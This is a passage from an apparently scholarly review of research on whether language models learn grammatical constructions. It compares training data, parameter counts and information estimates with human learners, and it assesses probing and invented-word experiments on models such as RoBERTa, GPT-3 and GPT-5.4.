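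Spoken and written words also give a learner different information. Speech has intonation, and the thing being discussed is often present. Bazin and colleagues point out that parents gesture, refer to visible objects and attend to the same things as the child, so a child may learn less from words on television than from a parent's words. A text-only model gets none of this help, but its text has consistent spelling and spaces between the words, whereas a baby has to find the words in a stream of sound. The handbook chapter, citing the linguists Tal Linzen and Marco Baroni, concludes that a direct comparison is unfair to both children and models.

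That seems right, and it is a reason not to read too much into the exact ratio. Bazin and colleagues found that researchers don't even agree on what proportion of a realistic collection should be speech to children. Still, no plausible correction for tokens or missing eyesight would close a gap of 150,000 to 1, so it is more useful to ask what models gain from the additional text.

### What models learn from the first 100 million words

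The chapter's main reply to the doubt about data comes from an experiment by Zhang, Warstadt and colleagues (2020). *When Do You Need Billions of Words of Pretraining Data?* compared versions of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, trained on different amounts of text. Twelve models were trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million or 1 billion words from Wikipedia and a website for self-published books, with three models for each amount. A thirteenth, the standard RoBERTa, was trained on about 30 billion words. If learning grammar required billions of words, the models trained on less text should have done badly on grammar tests.

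In one set of tests, Zhang and colleagues froze each model and trained a small separate network, called a probe, on the lists of numbers the model computed for a word or phrase. The probe had to predict a label, such as the word's part of speech or who did what to whom. Because a probe might learn the task by itself, they also ran the probes on models with random parameters and counted only the improvement over that baseline.

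They then scaled the scores from 0 for the worst model to 1 for the best. Models made 90 per cent of the possible improvement with fewer than 20 million words. For syntax alone, about 10 million were enough. Scores for semantic information, such as the roles that people and things play in an event, were still rising slightly at 100 million.

The exception was a test that requires common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", for instance, a reader has to know that large objects don't fit in small containers. Scores on this test rose significantly only between 1 billion and 30 billion words, although the test is noisy.

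Zhang and colleagues also tried minimal pairs, with 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each. With 100 million words of training, models came within 9 percentage points of people, and the next 30 billion words added only 6 points. The amount of text needed depended on the phenomenon:

- Models learned agreement, as in "the teacher is" and "the teachers are", almost entirely between 1 million and 10 million words. Agreement is very common, and the words involved are usually close together.
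- They took up to 100 million words to learn the patterns in questions and relative clauses, where a word such as "what" belongs with a gap much later in the sentence.
- No model reliably learned certain restrictions on quantifiers. "Nobody ate more than two cookies" is fine and "Nobody ate at least two cookies" is odd, but even the standard RoBERTa did poorly on pairs like this.

The results were very different when the researchers trained the models further on language-understanding tasks, such as answering yes-or-no questions about a passage or judging whether one sentence follows from another. On most of these tasks, the fastest improvement came after 1 billion words of pretraining, and scores were generally still rising at 30 billion.

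Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that the tasks may require knowledge of the world, which people acquire largely by seeing and handling things but a text-only model has to infer from text. If so, much of the additional text makes up for the model's lack of physical experience and has little to do with grammar. The second is that a model may encode a grammatical feature long before it uses it. Warstadt and others had earlier found that RoBERTa could represent many linguistic features after little training, but needed orders of magnitude more text before it preferred those features to superficial ones when generalizing. In that case, the additional text does matter for language, because grammatical knowledge is of little value to a model that doesn't use it.

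Other studies support the finding about syntax. One that Zhang and colleagues cite found that agreement improved greatly up to 10 million words of training text but little between 10 million and 80 million. Another found that a GPT-2 model trained on 42 million words did about as well on a syntax test as a similar model trained on 100 times as much. According to *How much pretraining data do language models need to learn syntax?* (2021), some of these researchers concluded that a model's design matters more than the amount of text it is trained on.

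The finding that understanding tasks require billions of words is less secure. A team at Google found that models trained on about 500 million words could do as well on such tasks as models trained on 34 billion. The team gave every model the same total amount of training, so those with little text were trained on it many times. Some of the apparent need for billions of words may therefore be a need for more training, which repeating the same text can partly provide.

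### How far this answers the doubt about data

The chapter concludes from the experiment that models capture syntactic and semantic information from 10 to 100 million words, and need the rest of their training data for knowledge of the world. This is a good reply to the argument that a model trained on 300 billion tokens must have needed them all to learn grammar. Critics can still ask whether a model can learn a particular construction from as many words as a child hears, and whether its training text resembles what children hear.

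The experiment leaves much room for doubt on both points. Its models were trained on encyclopedia articles and novels, which are unlike the speech a two-year-old hears. Its semantic tests covered roles and relations in a sentence, but not what a pattern such as "the X-er, the Y-er" contributes to meaning. The training procedure was also more forgiving than childhood, since a child gets only one attempt. For each of the three smaller amounts of text, Warstadt's team ran the training 25 times with different settings and kept the three models that predicted unseen text best.

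Zhang and colleagues conclude that, to the extent that models like RoBERTa approach human understanding of language at all, "they require far more data than humans to do so". The chapter leaves this out. Their conclusion is consistent with the chapter's point about grammar, but the same experiment supports the doubters if "understanding" includes drawing sensible conclusions from a passage. The best way to settle the question for grammar is to train models on what children hear, as the builders of human-scale models try to do.

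### Parameters and synapses

The obvious counterpart of a parameter is a synapse, the junction through which one nerve cell influences another. Learning changes the strength of synapses, much as training changes parameters. The chapter compares BERT's 110 million parameters and GPT-3's 175 billion with about 150 trillion synapses in the human brain, and concludes that models are still far below human capacity. On these figures, a person has about 860 synapses for every parameter in GPT-3 and about 370 for every parameter in Llama 3.1 405B.

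The figure of 150 trillion synapses is an estimate for the neocortex, the folded outer part of the brain. The chapter cites *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), in which Tang and colleagues stained tissue samples from autopsied brains, estimated synapse density, and combined this with the volume of each region. The entry *Number of synapses in cerebral cortex* in BioNumbers, a Harvard database, gives a similar figure of 140 trillion, based on about 20 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 connections each.

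Goldberg gives roughly 60 trillion connections for the whole brain. Since the neocortex is only part of the brain, her figure and the chapter's cannot both be right. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* notes that researchers know the number of synapses much less precisely than that of neurons. The disagreement hardly affects the argument, because even 60 trillion is about 340 times GPT-3's parameter count.

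A bigger problem with comparing parameters to synapses is that they work differently. A parameter in a trained model is a fixed number that the model typically multiplies by another number. The effect of a synapse can depend on its position on the cell and on the recent activity of neighbouring synapses. In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial networks to imitate a single neuron, to find out how much of this complexity matters.

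Researchers first trained an artificial network to imitate a textbook simplification of a neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total is high enough. A network with a single hidden unit could do this almost perfectly. They then used a detailed computer simulation of a large neuron from a rat's cortex, including its branches, membrane properties and many inputs. The network had to predict from the inputs the cell's voltage and whether it would fire in each millisecond. The networks that succeeded had seven layers with 128 channels each, and accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in voltage.

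Beniaguev and colleagues attribute most of the complexity to NMDA receptors, molecules at the synapse that respond to the voltage around them. An input can therefore have a larger effect when nearby inputs are active too, and the effect lasts for tens of milliseconds. Multiplying an input by a fixed number captures neither the influence of nearby inputs nor the duration of the effect.

The chapter summarizes the result as a five-layer network that matches one neuron. The version published in 2021, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, gives a range of five to eight layers. The number also depends on what the network has to imitate. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes earlier work in which two layers were enough, but that work predicted only a neuron's average firing rate, not the timing of each signal.

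The result doesn't give a fixed rate for converting between brains and models, because the number of parameters needed to imitate a neuron can change by a factor of more than 1,000 with the design of the imitation. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million parameters, according to *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, and the simulated neuron has 1,278 input channels, which makes about 7,200 parameters per input. *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron* (2023) describes another artificial neuron that accurately imitates the same kind of simulated cell with only 8,104 parameters, or about six per input. It needs fewer partly because its designers built in features of real neurons, such as memory that fades at different rates and branches that add up nearby inputs.

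Both numbers also describe only how one kind of cell responds to its inputs, not how it learns or what it contributes to speech. The experiments do support the claim that a synapse in a working neuron does more than a parameter, so comparing their counts probably underestimates the brain.

The chapter's reply first uses the number of synapses to reassure readers that models are small, but then says that artificial and biological neurons may not be comparable. If they aren't, the number of synapses gives readers little reason to think the models are small.

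### How much there is to know

Another way to compare sizes is to ask how much information a speaker needs to store. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, made a deliberately rough estimate. They measured what a person learns as a reduction in uncertainty:

$$\Delta H = H[R] - H[R \mid D]$$

Here $R$ is the fact about the language that the learner must discover, $D$ is what the learner hears, and $H$ is uncertainty measured in bits. A learner who narrows eight equally likely possibilities to one has learned three bits.

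Their best guess for an English-speaking adult is about 12.5 million bits, or a little over 1.5 megabytes, with bounds of roughly 0.8 million and 41 million bits. It breaks down as follows:

| Kind of knowledge | Best guess in bits |
|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
| Sounds that make up each word | 400,000 |
| Word meanings | 12,000,000 |
| Word frequency | 80,000 |
| Syntax | 697 |

Word meanings account for most of the total. Mollica and Piantadosi assume that an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms, and that each meaning is a region in a space with 300 dimensions. Specifying a meaning takes about one bit per dimension, so all 40,000 take about 12 million bits. For the lower bound, they suppose, very generously to believers in innate knowledge, that children are born with all 40,000 concepts and only have to learn which word goes with which concept. Even that takes about 554,000 bits.

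The estimate for syntax is tiny because it counts only how words group together. In "Bill met John", "met" could combine first with "Bill" or first with "John", so identifying the right grouping takes one bit. An 11-word sentence has 16,796 possible groupings, so identifying the right one takes about 14 bits. Mollica and Piantadosi made this calculation for 111 textbook sentences, chosen to cover the interesting structures of English, and added up the results.

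Construction grammarians have reason to object to this way of counting. Someone could know how to group the words in "She baked him something" without knowing that the pattern implies a transfer, or that English speakers avoid "She explained him the story". The estimate also leaves out intonation, the knowledge people use to interpret one another in conversation, and which words tend to follow others, as "a guess" follows "hazard".

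These omissions may not change the order of magnitude, however. On Mollica and Piantadosi's assumptions, a word takes about 312 bits to store, nearly all of them for meaning. If a speaker also knew 10,000 grammatical constructions (an invented number) at 312 bits each, the total would rise by about 3 million bits, to roughly 2 megabytes. The total would be much larger only if speakers knew far more constructions or each one took many more bits.

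Comparing Mollica and Piantadosi's estimate with a model's capacity requires a guess about how much each parameter can store. At one bit each, BERT's 110 million parameters could store almost nine times their best guess, and GPT-3's could store 14,000 times that guess. Even at a tenth of a bit per parameter, BERT could store nearly all of the estimated amount. This assumes that the model learns to store the knowledge efficiently, and in practice a model also uses its parameters for facts about the world and for the calculations themselves. Still, given the estimate, it is unsurprising that a model as small as BERT could represent a great deal of English grammar.

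Whether brains are much bigger than models depends on how size is measured. Mollica and Piantadosi cite the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who used people's performance in memory tasks to estimate the capacity of human memory at about a billion bits, far less than one would expect from the number of synapses. At one bit per parameter, GPT-3 has 175 times that capacity. The brain is hundreds of times larger than GPT-3 if one counts connections, but possibly much smaller if one counts what people can demonstrably remember. Landauer's method has its critics, and memory tests may miss much of what a brain stores, such as how to ride a bicycle.

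The amount a child must retain per word is also encouraging for the usage-based account. A child who hears 100 million words and ends up with 12.5 million bits of knowledge has to retain an average of only an eighth of a bit per word, or 1.25 bits if the child hears 10 million words. Mollica and Piantadosi still consider this remarkable, since it means learning nearly 2,000 bits a day for 18 years. They add that if anything specific to language is innate, it is more likely to help with word meanings than with syntax, which most of the debate has been about. Zhang and colleagues' models also learned syntax sooner than anything else, although their tests and Mollica and Piantadosi's calculation measure different things.

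### More text and fewer connections

By the usual counts, GPT-3 was trained on 3,000 times as much language as a person hears in childhood but had less than an 800th as many adjustable connections. A person has about 1.5 million neocortical synapses for each of those words, whereas GPT-3 has less than one parameter for each training token. If having plenty of room to memorize were a reason to deny that a learner has generalized, it would count against children more than against GPT-3. Synapses are also used for many other things, such as seeing and walking, but even if only one in 1,000 were used for language, there would be 1,500 for each word.

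The difference in data mainly concerns how models learn. It is a good reason not to treat GPT-3 as a model of a child, but it does little to show that GPT-3 can't understand a sentence, since a person who needed 500 driving lessons can still drive. The amount of text does, however, make understanding harder to test. OpenAI tried to remove its test questions from GPT-3's training text, but a bug left some in, and retraining would have cost too much. It also dropped several tests based on Wikipedia because the training text included all of Wikipedia.

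Comparing a model's size with the amount of text it was trained on helps test the suspicion that it simply stores that text. Suppose each parameter takes up 16 bits, a common format, and storing a token takes three bits, enough to pick one out of eight likely candidates. GPT-3 then has about nine bits for each token of training text, so we cannot rule out from size alone that it stored everything. NVIDIA's newer model has less than a hundredth of a bit per token, so it could store well under 1 per cent of its text exactly, even if it used its parameters for nothing else.

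Training a model on more text per parameter makes it less like a child, but it also makes wholesale memorization less feasible, so the model has to rely on regularities that hold across many sentences. These could be constructions or shallower patterns, such as "gave" being followed by "him" and then a noun. To tell these apart, researchers have to test models on sentences that are unlikely to be in any training text, including sentences with newly invented words.

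## Tests of whether models recognise constructions and extend them to new words

A model that has learned the double-object pattern should recognise it in "She baked him something" and in "She mooped him something", where the verb is invented. It should also avoid "She explained him the story". Researchers have tested models for all these abilities, but with each of their methods, a model can appear to have knowledge it lacks.

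### How to look for a construction in a model

One method is to train a probe, a small classifier of the kind Zhang and colleagues used, on a model's internal vectors. To look for "the X-er, the Y-er", researchers train the probe to tell sentences with this pattern from similar sentences without it. A good score shows that the vectors of the two sets differ, but the difference might reflect sentence length or topic rather than the construction. Even if the probe does detect the construction, the model may not use that information when it predicts words.

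Minimal pairs avoid the last problem because they use the model's own probabilities. If a model assigns a higher probability to "She told him the story" than to "She explained him the story", its preference matches English speakers' judgements. But "explained him the" is rare in any collection of text, so the model could have learned that these words rarely occur together without learning the general pattern.

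Researchers can also hide a word and measure the probability the model gives it based on the surrounding words. In "The more you think about it, the less you understand", a model that has learned the pattern should give a hidden "the" a probability close to 1. However, words can be predictable for reasons other than the construction. *Constructions are Revealed in Word Distributions* (Rozner, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Alice went to the hardware store and bought a hammer". RoBERTa gives a hidden "hardware" a probability of 0.92, presumably because the sentence contains "hammer".

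The simplest way to test a chatbot is to ask which of two sentences sounds more natural. But its answer also depends on how well it follows instructions and reasons about language. Rozner and colleagues point out that a model can fail such a test even though its probabilities reflect the construction.

### Early tests on BERT and RoBERTa

In *CxGBERT*, Tayyar Madabushi, Romain and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT could tell if two sentences contained the same construction. For example, "She didn't understand how I could do so poorly" and "We didn't know how or why" both contain a pronoun, "didn't", a verb and "how". They took the constructions from a list of 21,681 patterns that an algorithm had found by looking for words and word classes that tend to occur together.

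Guessing would score 50 per cent. BERT scored about 60 per cent without any training on the task, 86 per cent after 500 examples and 93 per cent with the full training set. A simpler network that started from fixed word vectors scored only 62 per cent with the full set. Since 500 examples cannot cover 21,681 patterns, BERT must have already contained much of the relevant information. But when the researchers kept BERT's parameters fixed and trained only new layers on top, the score was 69 per cent. Much of the improvement therefore came from adjusting BERT itself, which makes it harder to tell what information it contained beforehand.

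Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues doubted that all of the patterns were constructions. Some of the most frequent, such as a preposition followed by "his", have no clear meaning of their own. Many others were short, which may have made them easy to spot. *Construction Grammar Provides Unique Insight into Neural Language Models* adds that no linguist had checked the list. The experiment is better evidence that BERT detects recurring word combinations than that it has learned pairings of form and meaning.

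Li, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Neural reality of argument structure constructions*, used patterns that construction grammarians recognise. They adapted an experiment in which 17 people sorted 16 sentences into four piles by meaning. Each sentence combined one of four verbs with one of four patterns. "Chris threw Linda the pencil" could go with "Pat threw the keys onto the roof", which has the same verb, or with "Beth got Liz an invitation", which has the same pattern. On average, people's piles were closer to a sort by pattern than to a sort by verb. In a later study of Chinese learners of English, beginners sorted more by verb and advanced learners more by pattern.

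For each model, Li and colleagues averaged the token vectors in each sentence and used a clustering program to divide the sentences into four groups. They then counted how many sentences would have to move for the groups to match the verbs perfectly, and how many for them to match the patterns perfectly. The groups matched the verbs more closely for a small variant of RoBERTa trained on 1 million tokens, but matched the patterns more closely for models trained on 10 million tokens or more. The tendency to group by pattern increased with the amount of training text, up to 30 billion tokens.

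The parallel with language learners is suggestive, but the human results are not very stable. Two runs of the original experiment, with slightly different instructions, gave significantly different results. Some of the patterns also include a preposition or a second person's name, so the models may have grouped the sentences by form without representing what the forms mean. In a second experiment, Li and colleagues used nonsense sentences like "He daxed her the norp" and found that RoBERTa did associate the patterns with suitable meanings.

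### Constructions in word probabilities

Some constructions look identical but differ in meaning. In "It was so big that it fell over", the size causes the fall. In "I was so happy that I was freed", being freed causes the happiness. In "I was so certain that I saw you", neither part causes the other. The first sentence requires "so", but "very" could replace it in the other two.

If RoBERTa has learned this distinction, it should assign a much higher probability to a hidden "so" when the sentence describes a result. Rozner and colleagues found that a cut-off probability of 0.78 sorted 272 of 277 sentences correctly, or 98.2 per cent. Eleven sentences had at first seemed misclassified, but three of them had the wrong label and three were invalid. Probes that earlier researchers had trained on larger models to make the same distinction scored between 68 and 87 per cent.

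The method can also measure how much one word depends on another:

$$a_{i,j} = \mathrm{JSD}\left(P_i,\; P_{i\setminus j}\right)$$

Here $P_i$ is the model's set of probabilities for a hidden word at position $i$, and $P_{i\setminus j}$ is the same set when the word at position $j$ is hidden too. JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero if the two sets are identical and grows as they become more different. In "I was so excited that I saw you that I told my mom", the second "that" introduces the result of the excitement. In all 31 test sentences of this type, "so" had its strongest connection to the "that" introducing the result.

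RoBERTa also seems to have learned what can fill a construction's open slots. Rozner and colleagues tested the pattern in "day after day" with randomly chosen nouns, most of which had probably never appeared in that pattern in RoBERTa's training data. When the preposition was "after" or "upon", the model generally predicted that the two nouns would match. The researchers also hid 99 comparatives from the model in sentences such as "The higher you fly, the harder you fall". In 98 cases, at least 99 per cent of the words that RoBERTa rated as likely were comparatives.

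The method misses some constructions, however. For example, RoBERTa gives the band name "Green Day" a low probability unless another word, such as "band", suggests it. Rozner and colleagues conclude that a strong connection between words is neither necessary nor sufficient for a construction. They treat RoBERTa mainly as a summary of which words occur together in text, so their results show that text contains a lot of information about constructions. The usage-based account depends on this, and also on children being able to extract the information.

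### Patterns that people don't have

These experiments all start from a list of patterns and test whether a model has learned them, so they cannot find constructions that exist only in the model. Dunn and Eida (2025), in *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know*, collected 100 sentences for each of five clause types, including passives and double-object sentences. They then made up names such as "the Pristine Exemplar construction", gave GPT-4 one example sentence, and asked it to pick three more from a set of six.

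All six sentences belonged to the same clause type, so GPT-4 had no good grounds for choosing among them. Yet it sorted them consistently 90 to 95 per cent of the time, whatever the name or the example. It separated a passive about cyclones "driven by" warm water from a passive about social change "driven by" women's wishes, although Dunn and Eida could find no grammatical difference between the two groups. However, the instructions required GPT-4 to choose exactly three sentences, which pushed it to divide them.

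In a second experiment, a clustering program used vectors from Pythia, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, to divide each clause type into two groups. A probe trained on the same vectors told these groups apart with scores of 0.93 to 0.99, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.79 to 0.93 for the real clause types. The high scores were almost guaranteed, because the program had grouped sentences with similar vectors. The experiment shows that a high probe score does not establish that a construction exists, but it does not show that Pythia uses these groups to predict words.

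Dunn and Eida imagine a model that has learned 9,000 of a speaker's 10,000 constructions and another 20,000 that no speaker has. The usual tests would detect the 9,000 but miss the other 20,000.

### Familiar verbs

Speakers also have to know the limits of a construction. English speakers can say both "The ball rolled" and "Someone rolled the ball". They can also say "The man laughed", but not "Someone laughed the man", so they say "Someone made the man laugh" instead. Children make mistakes like this and eventually stop, although adults rarely correct them systematically.

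Construction grammarians often explain this by statistical preemption. A child who keeps hearing "made him laugh" where "laughed him" would have expressed the same thing concludes that "laughed him" is not English. On a rival account, called entrenchment, the more often people hear a verb in its usual patterns, the less willing they are to use it in others, so even hearing "He laughed" makes them less likely to say "laughed him".

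Ambridge and Blything (2024), in *Large language models are better than theoretical linguists at theoretical linguistics*, asked the GPT-3 model text-davinci-002 to rate the acceptability of sentences like "Someone laughed the man" and "Someone made the man laugh". Its ratings correlated with those of adults at 0.90 for the first type of sentence and 0.84 for the second. The correlation was 0.92 for the difference in acceptability between the two types. These correlations are high, but they don't by themselves support the claim that the model is a theory of how people learn which verbs can be used in the first type of sentence.

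A model could learn the limits of each familiar verb separately, so Ambridge and Blything also ran an informal test with three invented verbs, defined as particular ways of laughing, falling and disappearing. They used a less capable GPT-3 model because OpenAI had withdrawn text-davinci-002 by then. On a scale from 0 to 100, the model's preference for "made the rabbit" followed by the new verb was about 75.

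This suggests that the model inferred the restriction from the verbs' meanings. But the scores for the three verbs were almost identical, at 75.5, 75.6 and 75.5, and the test included no invented verb that should allow both patterns, such as one meaning to roll in a new way, for comparison. The model may instead have favoured sentences with "made".

### Stretching a new word to fit

In *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test with invented words on seven models, from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. They asked most of the models which of two sentences sounded more natural, presenting the options in both orders. For the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and for Qwen3-32B, they compared the sentences' surprisal instead.

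Their first experiment concerned coercion, in which people reinterpret a word to fit its construction. "A" normally goes with countable things, so people understand "a water" as a glass or bottle of water. Similarly, someone who "drained the bottle" drained what was in it. Using a container's name for its contents is common, but the reverse is odd, as in "Mary broke the wine". With real words, all seven models preferred the usual direction, in 66 to 99 per cent of cases.

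With invented words, a model first had to work out from a story what kind of thing each word referred to. In one story, Jim rinses a glempkit, puts it on the stove and corks it, so it must be a container. The story ends "Then he sipped the glempkit." In another, he blends a tropmir with milk and spreads it on dough, so it must be a substance. That story ends with Jim having "chipped the tropmir". Two people judged 60 such pairs and preferred endings like "sipped the glempkit" 94 per cent of the time. Qwen3-32B preferred them 85 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 75 per cent.

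The other five models scored between 49 and 65 per cent. Random guessing on the 60 pairs would score at least 60 per cent about one time in 13, so most of these results are little better than guessing. The evidence that larger models coerce new words therefore rests on two models. Their scores are still notable because neither could have encountered the word "glempkit" before. But preferring the sentence is weaker evidence of understanding than explaining that Jim drank the liquid, and tests of meaning measure that kind of understanding more directly.

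### Avoiding "the asleep cat"

English speakers say "the sleeping cat" and "the cat that was asleep", but they avoid "the asleep cat". They treat "afraid", "awake" and several other adjectives that begin with "a-" the same way. Meaning does not obviously explain this, since "the frightened child" is fine and "the afraid child" is not. Few speakers today know that these adjectives began as prepositional phrases.

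In 2011, Jeremy Boyd and Adele Goldberg found that people extend the restriction to new words. According to Bonial and colleagues, people put familiar adjectives like "asleep" before a noun 20 per cent of the time, compared with 78 per cent for other adjectives. With invented adjectives, the figures were 62 and 88 per cent. The difference was smaller but still clear, although nobody had told the participants that the invented words were restricted.

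Bonial and colleagues tested models on 40 items. They paired each adjective with one of similar meaning, such as "asleep" with "sleeping", so that meaning could not explain a difference. They then replaced both words with invented ones, as in "the asneld cat" and "the blelming cat". The table shows how often people and five of the models put each kind of adjective before the noun.

| | "Asleep" type, real | Matched adjective, real | "Asleep" type, invented | Matched adjective, invented |
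|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20% | 78% | 62% | 88% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 95% | 75% | 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 42.5% | 97.5% | 80% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 62.5% | 97.5% | 70% | 57.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.5% | 85% | 42.5% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 45% | 72.5% | 35% | 42.5% |

With real words, every model in the table avoided putting words like "asleep" before a noun, and GPT-5.4 did so more strongly than people. With invented words, the restriction almost disappeared. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Flash put words like "asneld" before the noun more often than the matched words. The other models showed differences of 5 to 7.5 percentage points, or two to three items out of 40.

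The two models that the researchers scored by surprisal showed a larger difference in the wrong direction. Both preferred words like "asneld" before the noun in 75 per cent of cases, but preferred the matched words there in only 30 per cent (Qwen3-32B) and 20 per cent (the base Llama model). The choice of invented words may partly explain this. "Blelming" looks like a verb ending in "-ing", so "the cat that was blelming" sounds especially natural.

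The models may have failed to apply the restriction because they didn't recognize "asneld" as an adjective of the "asleep" type. To test this, the researchers asked three of the models to classify the invented words as "restricted" or "ordinary", and the models were right at least 90 per cent of the time. Bonial and colleagues conclude that models can identify the category but don't apply the restriction. But the test may be too easy to support this conclusion, because a model could pass by detecting which words begin with "a".

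Bonial and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with people is also imperfect, because Boyd and Goldberg recorded what people produced, whereas most of the models chose between written sentences. OpenAI has since released stronger models than GPT-5.4, and the results may not apply to them.

### New verbs of selling and moving

The third experiment used the double-object pattern again. "Sell" fits it easily, but verbs for moving something while going along with it, such as "push" and "pull", do not. English speakers say "Push the box to me" rather than "Push me the box". Bonial and colleagues used short stories to introduce invented verbs of both kinds. A baker "blesped" a loaf for two pounds, and a conveyor belt "brulmed" boxes across a warehouse. The models then chose between sentences such as "Sarah brulmed the document to her sister" and "Sarah brulmed her sister the document".

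If models extend the restriction to new verbs, they should choose the double-object version more often for verbs like "blesp" than for verbs like "brulm". GPT-4o-mini chose it 35 per cent of the time for verbs like "blesp" and 12.5 per cent for verbs like "brulm". That is a difference of 22.5 points, compared with 30 for real verbs. For GPT-5.4, the difference fell from 22.5 points with real verbs to 12.5 with invented ones. In most of the other models, it was close to zero. DeepSeek V4-Flash chose the double-object version exactly 50 per cent of the time in every condition, as a model would if it always chose whichever option came first.

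The two OpenAI models therefore seem to have extended part of the restriction to verbs they had never seen. Bonial and colleagues do not count this as preemption, because the meaning of a verb like "push" may clash with the idea of giving someone something. The result fits the view that models extend a restriction more readily when it is based on meaning.

### Learning from what nobody says

Bonial and colleagues attribute the difference between coercion and preemption to the evidence each requires. In "sipped the glempkit", an example of coercion, the verb implies that the object is drinkable, so the context supplies both the conflict and its solution. Preemption is different because text does not mark where a writer avoided a phrase such as "the asleep cat". To learn from that absence, a model would have to compare what writers wrote with what they could have written, and prediction training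 gives no direct signal for this comparison.

That is only partly right, because prediction training does penalize words that fail to occur. The probabilities at each position add up to 1, so when training makes "black" more probable in "the black cat", other words must become less probable there. This is probably enough to teach a model to avoid "the asleep cat". But the model isn't given the message a writer wanted to convey, so the text doesn't show it that "the cat that was asleep" was used instead of "the asleep cat". A child who can see the cat has a better idea of what else the speaker might have said.

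Wang, Shi and Misra (2026), in *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization*, tested whether models learn to avoid a wording because a competing one appears in their training text, a process called preemption. They trained models with 115 million parameters on 26 million words of conversation between children and their caregivers. In one version of the text, they removed every sentence that used a particular verb in the "made me laugh" pattern. In another, they removed the same number of that verb's other uses. If preemption occurs, models trained without "made me laugh" should have been more likely to accept "Tommy laughed me".

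For most of the six verbs, these models were less likely to accept it. Wang and colleagues think this is because many verbs, such as "boil" and "move", occur in both patterns, so a model learns that the patterns go together and "made me laugh" becomes evidence for "laughed me" instead of against it. When they removed sentences like "made me laugh" for all verbs at once, they found a weak effect in the direction that preemption predicts. The experiment covers one kind of restriction in small models, and for "smile" there were only 15 sentences to remove. Still, it supports the suspicion that models learn the similarity between two wordings more easily than the competition between them.

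In *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They measured how much less likely 14 base models rated odd sentences like "She donated the library the books" than normal ones like "She donated the books to the library". Across 80 verbs, the differences in a 7-billion-parameter model correlated at 0.79 with people's preferences. When they trained a small GPT-2 model further on normal sentences, the difference between the two wordings grew by 0.73 bits per word, which they took as evidence that the normal wording suppresses the odd one.

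Wang and colleagues object that the gap can grow without the odd sentence becoming less probable. Suppose the odd sentence has a surprisal of 6 bits per word and the normal one 4. If further training lowers the normal sentence to 3 and leaves the odd one at 6, the gap grows from 2 to 3. When Wang and colleagues applied this measure to their own models, three verbs appeared to show preemption even though the odd sentences had become more probable. The correlation with human judgements is still good evidence that models know which familiar verbs fit which patterns, but the further training does not show that they learned this by preemption.

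Bonial and colleagues also have not quite shown that models cannot preempt, because preemption requires a learner to meet the competing wording, and their models never saw "asneld" in any sentence before the test. In a second experiment by Boyd and Goldberg, people more strongly avoided putting an invented adjective before a noun after they had met it once or twice in sentences like "The cat that was asneld". Giving models the same few sentences first would be a fairer test of whether they can learn from a speaker's choice to avoid a wording.

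## Tests of whether models grasp what constructions mean

Researchers test whether a model knows what a construction means by checking whether it draws the conclusion that the construction supports. Anyone who reads "He can't help Lisa, let alone Emma" can conclude that Emma is harder to help, although no word in the sentence means "harder". Models did badly on the earliest tests of this kind, partly because they were small and partly because of how researchers designed the tests.

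### Early failures

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Better Your Syntax, the Better Your Semantics?*, tested BERT, RoBERTa and the later, related DeBERTa on "the X-er, the Y-er". They began with form, using pairs of examples with the same words in a different order. "The harder the two cats fight" can begin a sentence of this type, but "The harder two fight the cats" almost certainly can't. Probes trained on the models' vectors easily distinguished the two. On more varied sentences from the web, the probes were at least 80 per cent accurate from each model's middle layers onwards.

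The test of meaning used short passages. One passage said that the stronger you are, the faster you are, and the weaker you are, the slower you are. It also said that Terry was stronger than John, and the model had to fill the gap in "Therefore, Terry will be ___ than John". A model that understood the rule should give "faster" a higher probability than "slower". The researchers generated 144,800 test sentences from 20 adjectives, their opposites and 33 names.

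Most scores were close to the 50 per cent that guessing would produce, and superficial preferences explained many of the answers. The larger version of BERT was right 37 per cent of the time when the wrong adjective was more recent, and 67 per cent when the researchers swapped the two rules so that the right adjective was more recent. The smallest DeBERTa almost ignored the rules, and still chose the same adjective in 99.7 per cent of cases when the researchers changed them so that stronger people were slower.

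To correct for such preferences, Weissweiler and colleagues divided each adjective's probability by its average probability in passages that gave no relevant information. With the most successful version of this correction, the larger RoBERTa scored between 69 and 78 per cent. They still concluded that no model performed clearly above chance, which seems too pessimistic about RoBERTa.

Weissweiler, Hofmann and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining pretrained language models' understanding of linguistic structures using construction grammar*, extended the study to OPT, a family of next-token models. At first OPT did very well at choosing between "Terry will be faster than John" and "John will be faster than Terry". But the names in the right answer were always in the same order as in the preceding sentence. The researchers therefore added passages in which Terry was "less strong" than John, so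 that the right answer reversed the names, and concluded that OPT had not used the construction's meaning either. These passages also required OPT to interpret "less" correctly, so it could have failed because of that word or because of the construction. The paper also gives two different uncorrected scores for one of the larger versions of DeBERTa, 48 per cent in one place and 67 per cent in another.

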